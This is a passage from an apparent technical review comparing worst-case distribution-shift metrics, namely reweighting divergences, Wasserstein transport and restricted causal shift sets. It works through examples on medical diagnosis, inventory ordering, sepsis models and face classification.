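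A second model with a higher error rate p′ also has a higher worst-case error. If p′ is at least q, any positive radius pushes its worst-case error above q. If p′ lies between p and q, convexity makes the left-hand side smaller than it was for the first model, so the second model reaches q before using the whole radius and can go beyond it.

| Ordinary error | Chi-squared, radius 0.25 | Total variation, radius 0.1 | Worst 20 percent |
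|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.9% | 15% | 25% |
| 10% | 25.0% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 40.0% | 30% | 100% |
| 30% | 52.9% | 40% | 100% |

Every column rises with the ordinary error, but the last column is the same for any two models that both misdiagnose at least 20 percent of patients. The values depend only on the ordinary error rate, not on which patients are misdiagnosed or what kind of mistake is made. For example, any model with 90 percent accuracy has a "robust accuracy" of 75 percent at a chi-squared radius of 0.25, so reporting both figures gives no more information than reporting the accuracy alone.

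Hu and colleagues point out that choosing a model's settings by this metric amounts to choosing them by ordinary accuracy, so they left the metric out of their main results. The theorem covers only reweighting. Researchers also use "robust accuracy" to mean accuracy on deliberately altered inputs, and that measure can rank models quite differently.

One way out is a graded loss such as cross-entropy, which takes many values and so allows crossings, though a model that is robust in cross-entropy need not be robust in errors. Hu and colleagues propose another. The user sorts the data into groups, for example by diagnosis or by the place where the data were collected, and the search may change only the sizes of the groups. For the chi-squared divergence and moderate radii, the worst-case error is then

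$$\bar{R} + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p_z\,(R_z - \bar{R})^2}$$

where R̄ is the ordinary error rate, R_z the error rate in group z and p_z the group's share of the data. The second square root is the standard deviation of the error rate between groups. It is zero for a model that does equally well on all of them.

Models A and B from the first section change order when the search is restricted. Model A misdiagnosed 5 percent of older children and 30 percent of younger children, and model B misdiagnosed 10 percent and 20 percent. At a radius of 0.25, an unrestricted search gives a worst-case error of 25.0 percent for A and 28.2 percent for B, so A ranks higher, as the theorem requires. If only the share of younger children may change, the standard deviation of the error rate between groups is 0.10 for A and 0.04 for B. The worst-case errors are then 15 percent for A and 14 percent for B,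 so B ranks higher.

The same reversal appeared in Hu and colleagues' experiments. On adult, a standard benchmark, a model given ordinary training had an error of 15.3 percent, and a model trained against shifts in the mix of classes had an error of 18.7 percent. By the theorem, the first model must also have the lower worst-case error under any unrestricted f-divergence search, provided that error is below 100 percent. When the search could change only the mix of classes, with a KL radius of 0.5, the first model's worst-case error was 30.4 percent and the second's was 19.1 percent. The restricted metric is more informative, but its reliability depends on the choice of groups.

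### Sensitivity depends on the measure

For small shifts, the worst-case loss is approximately the mean loss plus the shift size times the sensitivity, the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the shift grows from zero. Gotoh and colleagues derive this rate for several reweighting measures and find that it depends on a different feature of the losses for each measure. For smooth f-divergences, the shift size is the square root of the radius, as in the previous section's formula.

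| Shift set | Sensitivity | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Total variation | Half the range | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Worst fraction, shrinking from 100 percent | Mean minus minimum | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Mean blended with worst 20 percent | Worst-20-percent average minus mean | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Mean blended with worst 10 percent | Worst-10-percent average minus mean | 0.40 | 0.81 |

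The first row uses the form (w − 1)², and its value would be √2 times as large for KL. The second row uses total variation without the factor of one half, and its value would double if that factor were included. In the last two rows, the shift size is the proportion of the blend that comes from the worst fraction.

Model C is less sensitive in three rows and model D in two. The third row differs from the others because it depends on the patients for whom the model does best. When the search can make each case only slightly more common, it takes the probability from the easiest cases first. The resulting rise in mean loss depends on how much better than average the model did on those cases. A model can therefore lower this sensitivity by getting worse on its easiest patients. If C's loss on its eight easy kinds rose from 0.1 to 0.15, its mean loss would rise to 0.24, but its mean minus minimum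 would fall from 0.10 to 0.09.

All these sensitivities measure the spread of the losses, and Gotoh and colleagues prove that each is zero only if the loss is the same for everyone. A model with a loss of 0.9 on every patient would have zero sensitivity but be useless, so a sensitivity has to be read alongside the mean loss.

The average over the worst fraction α of cases cannot exceed the mean by more than √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations. Jonathan Li proves limits of this kind for all law-invariant coherent risk measures. For the worst 20 percent, the limit is two standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.60 for C and 0.73 for D. Model C is exactly at its limit, while D, at 0.55, is well below. For the worst 10 percent, the limit is three standard deviations above the mean, and D is at its limit of 1.00 while C is below its own. A reader can therefore calculate a limit for each model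 from its published mean and standard deviation, but cannot tell from those two numbers which model is better.

### An order that is robust to one shift and fragile to another

Gotoh and colleagues' inventory example shows the effect of deliberately improving one of these sensitivities. A shop pays 2 for each item, sells it for 10 and loses a further 4 for each customer it has to turn away. Demand usually comes from a distribution with a mean of 10, but one time in ten the mean is 100. Across 100 simulated demands, ordering 24 items gives the highest average profit.

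The robust order is 44 items under a chi-squared shift set but 18 under a worst-fraction set in which no case becomes more than 1.45 times as common (the worst 69 percent). The two sets move the order in opposite directions because of the shop's prices.

| Order | Profit if demand equals the order | Loss if demand is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 144 | 584 |
| 24 | 192 | 512 |
| 44 | 352 | 272 |

The large order of 44 protects the shop against rare days of very high demand, which make up the long tail of its losses, so it reduces the standard deviation of the losses. It also raises the profit on the best days, which widens the gap between the mean loss and the minimum loss. The small order of 18 narrows that gap because it reduces the cost of unsold stock on the many slow days and lowers the profit on the best days. However, it makes the days of very high demand worse, and by the chi-squared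 measure it is less robust than the order of 24, which was chosen without regard to robustness.

The protection from the order of 44 is also expensive, since average profit falls from 13.2 to 3.3 while the chi-squared sensitivity falls from 211 to 186 in Gotoh and colleagues' units. They recommend looking at the distribution of losses first, then choosing a shift set whose sensitivity covers the part that causes concern. For this shop, the obvious danger is the rare days of very high demand, so the worst-fraction set seems a poor choice.

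Not every pair of measures conflicts like this. In the same example, KL, total variation and the blend with the worst 10 percent give the same family of orders as chi-squared. In a second example, Gotoh and colleagues used 1,082 months of returns to choose investments among 30 industry portfolios, aiming to keep the average of the worst 10 percent of losses low. Protecting the portfolio against total variation shifts also made it less sensitive to shifts in the worst-fraction set, and vice versa, although each method was most efficient at reducing sensitivity to the shifts it was designed for.

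## Reweighting cases or changing them

The metrics compared so far only reweight the recorded patients, whereas a transport measure allows changes to their data. When the loss is the error rate, the two approaches pick entirely different patients and can rank two models in opposite orders.

### The cost of moving cases

The most common transport measure is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into another:

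$$W_1(Q,P) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\|z - \hat z\|$$

Here ẑ is an original case, z is the case it becomes, and π is a plan that matches the cases of P with those of Q. The type-2 version averages the squared distances and takes the square root, so one long move increases the result more than several short moves of the same total length.

If an ultrasound machine reads every appendix a millimetre too wide, and diameters of 6, 7 and 8 millimetres are equally common, the Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted readings is 1 millimetre. The KL divergence of the shifted readings from the original ones is infinite, because 9 millimetres never occurs in the original readings. Under a transport measure, the contribution of that new reading depends only on its distance from a recorded one, so the search for the worst-case shift can include inputs that nobody has seen before.

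A transport measure also allows reweighting, but it measures the shift by how far patients move. Turning all the 6-millimetre patients into 8-millimetre patients moves a third of the patients by 2 millimetres, an average of 0.67 millimetres across all patients. Turning them into 7-millimetre patients halves that average, whereas the KL divergence is the same for both changes.

When cases have more than one variable, measuring the distance between them requires choosing how many millimetres of appendix equal a year of age. Blanchet and colleagues use the squared distance between the inputs and do not let the true answer change, so a healthy child cannot become a sick one. Rescaling a variable changes the worst case under such a distance, but not under any reweighting measure.

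Lagrange's method again splits the search into a separate problem for each case. With λ as the price of a unit of movement, case i goes to the point z that maximizes

$$\ell(z) - \lambda\,\|z - \hat z_i\|$$

and stays where it is if no move raises its loss by more than the move costs. A reweighting search needs only a list of the model's losses on the recorded patients. This search also needs the model's losses on altered patients, so the evaluator must be able to run the model. With n recorded cases, the worst-case shift has at most n + 1 distinct cases, as *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) notes. Each recorded case therefore has one destination, except perhaps for one case that splits in two.

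### Sensitivity to movement

For small shifts, the best use of the budget is to spend all of it on the most damaging move available. Gotoh and colleagues show that the sensitivity for the type-1 distance is the steepest rise in loss per unit moved, over all recorded cases and all destinations:

$$\max_i \max_z \frac{\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z_i)}{\|z - \hat z_i\|}$$

The reweighting sensitivities in the previous section, such as the standard deviation and half the range, depend only on the distribution of losses. This one depends on how the loss changes between and beyond the recorded patients. A model with the same loss on every recorded patient has zero sensitivity to reweighting, but its loss may rise steeply with a small change in a reading. Because the formula takes a maximum, a single patient can determine the result.

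This sensitivity can be the same for very different decisions, as in the shop example from the previous section. If unsold stock has no resale value, the shop loses 10 in sales for each unit by which demand falls short of the order, and 4 for each unit by which demand exceeds it. The steepest rise in loss is therefore 10 for every order between the smallest and largest recorded demand. Chi-squared raised the robust order from 24 to 44 and the worst-fraction set lowered it to 18, but a type-1 Wasserstein set leaves it at 24 over a wide range of radii. For larger radii, the order jumps outside the range of recorded demand, which makes no business sense. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that the type-1 set may be a poor choice for this problem.

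### Cases already wrong and cases nearly wrong

When the loss is the error rate, a reweighting search makes misdiagnosed patients more common. A transport search leaves those patients unchanged, because their loss is already 1 and no change to their data can raise it. Instead, it moves correctly diagnosed patients just across the decision boundary, where the model's diagnosis changes, starting with those closest to the boundary because they need the smallest changes. None of the patients who gain weight in the reweighting search are moved in the transport search.

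Suppose that model G misdiagnoses 10 percent of patients, and the patients it diagnoses correctly all lie at distance 0.5 from its decision boundary. Model H misdiagnoses 15 percent, and its correctly diagnosed patients all lie at distance 2. Moving patients by an average of 0.1 can push 0.1/0.5 = 20 percent of them across G's boundary but only 0.1/2 = 5 percent across H's.

| Metric | Model G | Model H | Better model |
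|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 10% | 15% | G |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.25 | 25.0% | 32.9% | G |
| Worst 20 percent | 50% | 75% | G |
| Average movement 0.02 | 14% | 16% | G |
| Average movement 0.1 | 30% | 20% | H |
| Average movement 0.3 | 70% | 30% | H |

By Hu and colleagues' theorem, G has the lower worst-case error under every measure that reweights the whole distribution, until that error reaches 100 percent. Under the transport measure, G has the lower worst-case error only up to an average movement of 0.033, where both models have 16.7 percent error, because G's error rises by 2 per unit of movement and H's by 0.5.

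Measuring the smallest shift that produces a given error rate leads to the same conflict. With reweighting, the smallest shift that raises the error rate to 20 percent has a KL divergence of 0.044 for G and 0.009 for H, which makes G look almost five times as robust. With transport, the smallest such shift has an average movement of 0.05 for G and 0.10 for H, which makes H look twice as robust. Both results are correct. G is the better choice if the next hospital's patients differ only in their mix, while H is better if its scanners are noisier.

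The two groups of patients separate cleanly only because the error rate counts each diagnosis as either right or wrong. Cross-entropy keeps rising as a patient moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a transport search that uses it may also move patients whom the model already misdiagnoses.

### A price for each kind of change

Blanchet and colleagues built a criterion that allows both kinds of change and gives each its own price. The search may move a case from x̂ to x and give it a weight w, at a cost of

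$$\theta_1\, w\,\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \theta_2\,\varphi(w)$$

where φ is the function for KL or chi-squared from the earlier section. The weights must average 1. The criterion is the lowest average cost at which the model's loss reaches a chosen unacceptable level, so a higher value means a more stable model. An infinite θ₁ forbids movement and leaves only reweighting, as in Namkoong and colleagues' measure. An infinite θ₂ forbids reweighting.

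Every case in the worst-case shift goes through two steps. It first moves to the point where its net harm is greatest, which is

$$g_i = \max_z \; h\,\ell(z) - \theta_1\, d(z, \hat z_i)$$

where d is the squared distance and h is the value of a unit of loss in units of cost. It then receives a weight that, for KL, is proportional to exp(g_i/θ₂). The chi-squared weights are again linear in the net harm and cut off at zero.

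With the error rate as the loss, g_i is h for a patient the model already misdiagnoses. For a correctly diagnosed patient, g_i is h minus the penalty for moving that patient to the decision boundary, or zero if the penalty exceeds h. The worst-case shift therefore gives misdiagnosed patients the most weight, moves patients near the boundary across it, and leaves the rest unchanged but with less weight.

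Models G and H illustrate the effect of the penalties. The table gives the criterion for reaching a 30 percent error rate, using the KL form of φ. The squared distance to the boundary is 0.25 for G and 4 for H.

| Allowed changes | θ₁ | θ₂ | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only | ∞ | 0.2 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.019 | 0.029 |
| Movement only | 0.2 | ∞ | 0.010 | 0.120 |

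G is more stable in the first row and H in the other two. When both changes are allowed, G's worst case combines reweighting and changing cases, while H's only reweights them. For G, the share of patients it already misdiagnosed grows from 10 to 12.5 percent, and another 17.5 percent cross its decision boundary. For H, the already misdiagnosed share doubles from 15 to 30 percent, and no patients cross because the boundary is too far away.

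Blanchet and colleagues drew these worst cases for a toy problem with 200 points in two classes and a logistic regression model. They first raised the cross-entropy from 0.1 to 0.5. Reweighting alone put very large weights on a few points near the boundary, while movement alone shifted many points a long way. When the penalties on reweighting and movement were both 0.4, the points moved moderately and no small group dominated.

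They then raised the error rate from 1 to 30 percent. Only two of the 200 points were initially misclassified, so reweighting alone has to make each of them 30 times as common, while moving points alone has to push about 58 correct ones over the boundary. They consider the mixed worst case more reasonable. They judged this from a plot of two variables, and 76 variables can't be inspected the same way.

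Their main experiments used three real datasets. One task was to predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000, and another was to predict whether a low-income Californian has public health insurance. The last was to predict deaths among 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients. For each task they trained a small neural network in three ways:

- Ordinary training minimizes the average loss.
- Adversarial training alters each input to raise the loss, with a penalty for distance, and fits the model to the altered inputs.
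- Tilted training gives examples with a high loss exponentially more influence.

On the income task, adversarial training and tilted training both produced much more stable models than ordinary training. Adversarial training scored higher when the metric put a low penalty on changing cases, and tilted training scored higher when the penalty on reweighting them was low. The pattern was the same on the insurance and COVID-19 tasks. A developer who tested only one kind of shift would therefore have picked a different model depending on which kind it was.

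The experiment is less independent evidence than it looks, because adversarial training minimizes nearly the same quantity that the movement-only search maximizes, and tilted training has the same relation to the KL search. The result confirms that the criterion responds to the changes it was designed to detect, but the experiment didn't test the models on a real shift. The unacceptable loss on the income task was also extreme, at an average cross-entropy of 3.0. A model would have that loss if it always gave the true answer a probability of about 5 percent, compared with 0.69 if it always gave 50 percent.

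### Gaussian noise, where the searches nearly agree

In some problems, the two kinds of search give similar worst cases. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* (Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that keep a system steady under random disturbances, such as a drone in gusty wind. The cost is quadratic in the system's errors, and the original noise is zero-mean Gaussian. The expected cost is then tr(ΣM), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, M describes how much each direction of noise adds to the cost, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

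They derived the worst-case covariance for a KL ball, a type-2 Wasserstein ball and a Frobenius ball, which limits the sum of the squared changes in the covariance matrix's entries:

$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{F}} = \Sigma_0 + \frac{\epsilon}{\|M\|_F} M, \qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{KL}} = \Big(\Sigma_0^{-1} - \frac{2}{\theta}M\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{W}} = \Big(I - \frac{1}{\theta}M\Big)^{-1}\Sigma_0\Big(I - \frac{1}{\theta}M\Big)^{-1}$$

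Here Σ₀ is the original covariance, ε is the Frobenius radius, and θ is a Lagrange multiplier that takes a different value for each ball. If M and Σ₀ commute, meaning the noise and the loss have the same principal directions, all three worst cases keep these directions and change only the variance along each.

Suppose sideways gusts have a variance of 1 and add 2 to the expected loss per unit of variance, while forward gusts have a variance of 4 and add 1 per unit. The expected loss is then 6. The table shows the worst cases that raise it to 9.

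| | Original | Frobenius | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of sideways gusts | 1 | 2.20 | 1.24 | 1.85 |
| Variance of forward gusts | 4 | 4.60 | 6.52 | 5.31 |

The KL search mostly strengthens the forward gusts, which were already strong, because it can only make recorded kinds of gust more or less common, and more of the strong ones are forward. The Wasserstein search stretches each gust by a factor that depends only on its cost, so the sideways gusts grow more in proportion. An engineer would see the same two directions in every column but might protect the drone against different winds depending on the search.

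The metrics probably agree on directions largely because Gaussian noise gives every possible gust some probability, so reweighting can reach any gust that moving cases could create. The agreement also fails when M and Σ₀ don't commute, because the Wasserstein search may then rotate the noise and even reduce its variance in some directions.

Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues also prove that the controller that is best for ordinary noise is best under all three measures, because it has the lowest cost for every possible covariance matrix. The proof covers controllers that can use the full state of the system without further limits. If engineers restrict the controller, for example by capping the strength of its response, improving its performance in one direction may worsen it in another, and the worst-case covariance can then affect the ranking.

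### Complaints about unrealistic worst cases

Researchers who design these sets often complain that either kind of change alone produces unrealistic worst cases. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, object that KL sets cannot include cases outside the recorded data, and that the usual approximations of Wasserstein sets are too pessimistic. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* similarly objects that the Wasserstein worst case consists of a few isolated points even when the true distribution is known to be continuous. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, ask for distributions that are "adverse but plausible".

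*On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from power planning. Demand is usually 1, 1.5 or 2, but with a probability of 1 percent it is 4. The plant can supply 2 units at a cost of 1 each, and every unit of unmet demand costs 10. Because demand here can take only the recorded values, the transport search just reweights them, and moving probability farther uses more of its budget. With a budget of 0.15, it moves 7.5 percent of the probability from a demand of 2 to a demand of 4. The extreme event becomes 8.5 times as common, and the planner builds three times as much extra capacity as the original data would justify.

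Their remedy is to measure a shift by a weighted sum of the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence. With 97 percent of the weight on KL, the probability of the extreme event rises to only 4.79 percent. Most of this improvement seems to come from a smaller shift, since the new worst case raises the expected cost by about 0.79 and the plain Wasserstein one raises it by 1.5. A plain Wasserstein search limited to the same increase in expected cost would raise the probability of the extreme event to about 4.9 percent. The KL term does change where that probability comes from. The plain search takes it all from the nearest demand level, while the combined search takes most of it from the lowest.

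Shen and colleagues also prove that their combined set contains only recorded cases, because any new case makes the KL term infinite. Adding the two distances together therefore removes the main advantage of transport, which is that it can include new cases. Blanchet and colleagues avoid this by attaching the weights to the cases after they have moved.

Other designs change the transport measure. Sinkhorn sets spread the worst case over all the values that a chosen reference distribution allows, so a continuous reference gives a continuous worst case. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) replaces the single transport distance with a list of transport constraints, to exclude irrelevant distributions from the Wasserstein ball.

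Wen and Yang instead search among the distributions that can be produced by a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The search can change the model's parameters as long as the model still fits the original data to within a set error. This limits the KL divergence in the reverse direction, from the original distribution to the new one. That divergence stays finite when new cases appear, as long as the old ones remain possible, so the worst case can include inputs outside the data. *3D-Learning* (2026) uses diffusion models in the same way to train models for the decisions that follow from their predictions.

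Wen and Yang tested their method on renewable-energy prediction, using data from other places and years. The average squared error was 0.0163 for the model trained with diffusion sets, 0.0288 with KL sets, 0.0342 with Wasserstein sets and 0.0450 with ordinary training. The Wasserstein method beat the KL method on only one of the six test sets they list individually, the one with the smallest shift, even though they measured shift size by Wasserstein distance, which might seem to favour the Wasserstein method.

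## Which variables are allowed to shift

Most of the searches described so far could shift all the patient variables at once. A developer who expects a narrower change can restrict the search to certain variables, and the worst case then depends heavily on which ones.

### Joint, input and conditional shifts

A joint shift can change anything, including how often patients with identical records turn out to be ill. An input shift, or covariate shift, changes the mix of inputs but not the chance of each diagnosis given the inputs. A conditional shift changes how one variable depends on others, such as how often doctors order a test for patients of a given age, but leaves everything else the same.

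Subbaswamy and colleagues cover all three with one scheme. The user sorts the variables into fixed variables Z, mutable variables W and remaining variables V. The distribution then splits into three factors, and the search may replace only the middle one:

$$P(V, W, Z) = P(V \mid W, Z)\; P(W \mid Z)\; P(Z)$$

If Z is empty and W holds all the inputs, the search covers input shifts. If W also holds the diagnosis, it covers joint shifts. To study test ordering, the user makes the test order the only mutable variable and fixes the information that doctors rely on when deciding whether to test.

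The search selects patients by W and Z alone, so it can't pick out the misdiagnosed ones. If a model misdiagnoses 40 percent of the younger patients who had a test, making this group more common adds 60 correct diagnoses for every 40 wrong ones. As in the method of Li and colleagues, the search therefore works on the average loss of each group, written μ(W, Z):

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_Q[\mu(W,Z)], \qquad \mu(W,Z) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell \mid W, Z]$$

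Suppose that a model diagnoses 100 patients, half of them younger and half older.

| Patients | Number | Misdiagnosed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, tested | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Younger, not tested | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Older, not tested | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Older, tested | 30 | 3 | 10% |

The next table gives the error rate in the worst half of these patients, depending on what may shift.

| What may shift | Worst-case error | Share of younger patients |
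|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 50% |
| Test ordering, given age | 28% | 50% |
| Age and test ordering | 34% | 100% |
| Everything | 48% | 34–86% |

When only test ordering may shift, the search takes the worst half of each age group, which raises the testing rate among younger patients from 40 to 80 percent and lowers it among older ones from 60 to 20 percent. When age may shift too, it keeps only the younger patients. When everything may shift, it keeps all 24 misdiagnosed patients and adds any 26 others, so the age mix isn't fixed.

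Each shift set in the table contains the one above it, so the worst-case error cannot fall from one row to the next. Li and colleagues describe the choice of attributes as a scale from groups defined by a single variable to the most conservative case, in which the attributes include every input and the diagnosis.

### Estimating an average that nobody observes

Subbaswamy and colleagues call the result of their search the worst subsample. If α is its share of the patients, the worst-case loss is

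$$R_\alpha = \sup_{h}\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z) \mid Z] = \alpha$$

where h, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of patients with given values of W and Z that enter the subsample. The constraint forces the search to take the same share of patients at every value of Z, which keeps the distribution of Z as it was. In effect, the formula computes a worst-fraction average separately for each value of Z and then averages the results.

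A dataset records the loss of each patient but not μ, the average loss of similar patients. The evaluator has to fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from W and Z, along with a cut-off η(Z), the level of average loss above which patients enter the subsample. Flexible machine-learning models smooth their predictions, so putting them straight into the formula can give a biased answer. Subbaswamy and colleagues split the data into parts, fit both quantities on all parts but one, and compute for each patient in the part left out

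$$\frac{1}{\alpha}(\hat\mu - \hat\eta)_+ + \hat\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat\mu > \hat\eta]\,(\ell - \hat\mu)$$

The estimate is the average over all patients. The first two terms give the worst-case loss according to the second model, and the last term corrects it using the selected patients' actual losses. For example, if the second model predicts an average loss of 0.3 for these patients and their actual average is 0.4, the correction adds the missing 0.1. The estimate's error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patients, even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly. The variance grows with 1/α², so a small subsample requires a large dataset. Smoothing can also hide rare groups with high losses and make the worst case look too mild.

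Li and colleagues, who developed a similar estimator at about the same time, dispute that this one is debiased. They argue that the cut-off is also estimated, so its error needs its own correction, and that the proof applies a theorem about optimization to a formula that involves no optimization. They may be right about the proof, but the estimator still seems to be debiased. A small error in the cut-off changes the average of the formula in proportion to 1 − P(μ > η | Z)/α, which is zero at the true cut-off because exactly a share α of patients lies above it.

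### A sepsis model and a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their data covered 278,947 emergency department encounters over four years at one hospital, Hospital A, and 2.1 percent involved sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained two random forests on the rest, using 17 features from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. They trained the "classical" model in the ordinary way. For the "robust" model, they weighted the training patients so that test orders became roughly random with respect to sepsis and demographics, which should stop the model from treating a test order as a sign of disease.

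When all the inputs could shift, the worst 60 percent of patients had a very different age distribution from the full sample. The age distribution stayed the same when only test ordering could shift, because demographics, including age, were held fixed along with disease status.

The researchers checked their worst-case estimates against data from Hospital B, a second hospital in the same network. Its patients resembled those of Hospital A in age and sex, but its doctors ordered a lactate blood test for 23 percent of patients, compared with 11 percent at Hospital A. In the worst subsamples from Hospital A, the ordering rate rose as the subsample shrank, reaching 23 percent when the subsample held 39 percent of the patients. The researchers expected the classical model's accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than its estimated accuracy on that subsample. The two were roughly equal, and the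 result at Hospital B lay well within the 95 percent confidence interval.

The check supports the method, but it is a favourable one because the researchers took the size of the subsample from Hospital B's own ordering rate, which a developer would not know before deployment. It is also a little surprising that real doctors ordered tests in almost the most harmful way the data allowed. Other differences between the hospitals, such as Hospital B's slightly higher sepsis rate (2.8 percent), may have contributed.

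When only test ordering could shift, the robust model did better than the classical one, with each evaluated on its own worst subsample. Its lead grew as the subsamples shrank and was statistically significant at 10 percent of patients and below. On its own worst subsamples, the classical model was also more accurate at every size than qSOFA, a simple bedside score that many hospitals already use.

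As the subsamples shrank, the correlation between having sepsis and having a test fell, so the classical model should do worse at hospitals where doctors test nearly everyone. Accuracy fell only slightly even when the ordering rate doubled, and the researchers concluded that the model is safe under a wide range of ordering patterns. That conclusion depends on accuracy being the right measure. A model that always predicted "no sepsis" would be 97.9 percent accurate at Hospital A, and no change in test ordering could lower that figure as long as disease status stayed fixed.

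### Changing a named mechanism

Thams and colleagues restrict the search further. Their user names a mechanism, such as the doctors' decision to order a test, and also says in which ways it may change. If O is the test order, A the patient's age and Y the disease (1 if present), the shifted testing rate is

$$P_\delta(O = 1 \mid A, Y) = \sigma\big(b(A,Y) + \delta_0 + \delta_1 Y\big)$$

where b is the original log-odds of a test and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The parameter δ₀ changes testing for everybody, and δ₁ adds a further change for sick patients. The shift size is a limit on the length of the vector of all such parameters. Several mechanisms can shift at once, each with its own parameters.

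To find the worst δ, they approximate the expected loss near the original data by a quadratic function:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

For a single yes-or-no variable W with one parameter, the slope a is the average of cov(ℓ, W | Z). In the example, this measures how much the model's loss rises or falls when a test is ordered, among patients of the same age and disease status. The curvature H is a similar covariance between the loss and the squared deviation of W from its expected value. An evaluator can estimate both from the original data, and fast algorithms can maximize a quadratic function within a ball.

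An alternative is to reweight the patients and maximize the weighted loss. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a few very large weights can dominate it. In an example with a normally distributed variable whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, the variance of the weighted estimate grows roughly like exp(δ²), while the variance of the quadratic estimate grows like δ⁴.

### The hospital that tests only healthy patients

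A simulated example of laboratory testing gives the clearest comparison between this method and the worst subsample. Half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73 percent of the sick and 27 percent of the healthy. The model has learned to associate testing with disease and a missing test with health, and it is right 75 percent of the time.

The worst subsample can contain only tested patients among the healthy and only untested ones among the sick, as long as it includes no more than 27 percent of each group. This is why the worst 20 percent gave the unrealistic hospital described in the first section. Even the worst half of patients is odd, since doctors would test 54 percent of the healthy and 46 percent of the sick by the formula of Thams and colleagues.

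They suggest that developers show each worst case to domain experts and tighten the set until the experts find it believable. In their illustration this takes three rounds:

| Allowed shift | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any δ₀ and δ₁ | Every healthy patient tested, no sick ones | 16% |
| Any δ₀, with δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody tested | 50% |
| δ₀ only, testing falls by at most 20 points | Less testing for everyone | 69% |

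In the last round the testing rate falls to 49 percent for sick patients and 11 percent for healthy ones, and no kind of patient becomes more than 1.9 times as common. With the same limit on the weights, a search that could change test ordering separately for the sick and the healthy would lower accuracy to 55 percent. If everything could shift, accuracy would fall to 52 percent. So most of the extra drop in accuracy comes from letting doctors test the healthy more while testing the sick less. Doctors would have to judge whether a hospital could ever do that, because it can't be determined from the data.

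### The image experiment

Thams and colleagues also tested their search on a model that classifies gender from pictures of faces. They needed to create new data to measure the true effect of each shift, so they trained an image generator on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. They set eight attributes, such as age, baldness, glasses and lipstick, by known rules, then generated faces to match. The search could change 31 parameters, which controlled how often each attribute occurred given the attributes it depended on.

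At a shift size of 2, the quadratic search lowered the model's accuracy from 91.2 to 87.4 percent on average over 100 simulations, while the weighting search lowered it to 88.9 percent. The quadratic search found the more harmful shift in 96 of the 100 runs, and it took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 for the weighting search. In a typical run, its worst-case shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7 to 10.9 percent and reduced the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4 to 86.8 percent. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much.

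For larger shifts, the two searches went wrong in different ways. For each search, the table gives the accuracy it predicted and the model's accuracy under the shift it found.

| Shift size | Quadratic search: true | Quadratic search: predicted | Weighting search: true | Weighting search: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
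| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The weighting search was far too pessimistic even at a shift size of 2. A search over noisy estimates tends to pick a shift whose harm is overestimated by chance, and this probably affects other worst-case metrics too. The quadratic approximation was good for small shifts and poor for large ones, as the theory predicts. The best combination used the quadratic search to find the shift and weighting to estimate its harm. At a size of 10, it predicted 62.5 percent, and the true value was 64.8.

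The researchers wrote the rules that connected the attributes, an advantage that real projects lack. The method also can't represent changes in how faces with the same attributes look, such as those a new camera might cause.

### Impossible shifts and forgotten ones

The objection to general shift sets is that they specify how large a shift is but not how it could arise. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that a ball large enough to contain the relevant shifts may also contain impossible ones, while a smaller ball may leave out relevant shifts. Shrinking the radius until the worst case looks believable therefore doesn't solve the problem.

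The case for them is that nobody can list every change in advance. Li and colleagues show this with the warfarin data, where a dosing model's error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. A developer who had listed age groups and racial groups separately would have missed the worst combinations. In the table of 100 patients, a developer who considered only test ordering would report a worst-case error of 28 percent and miss that a younger intake raises it to 34 percent.

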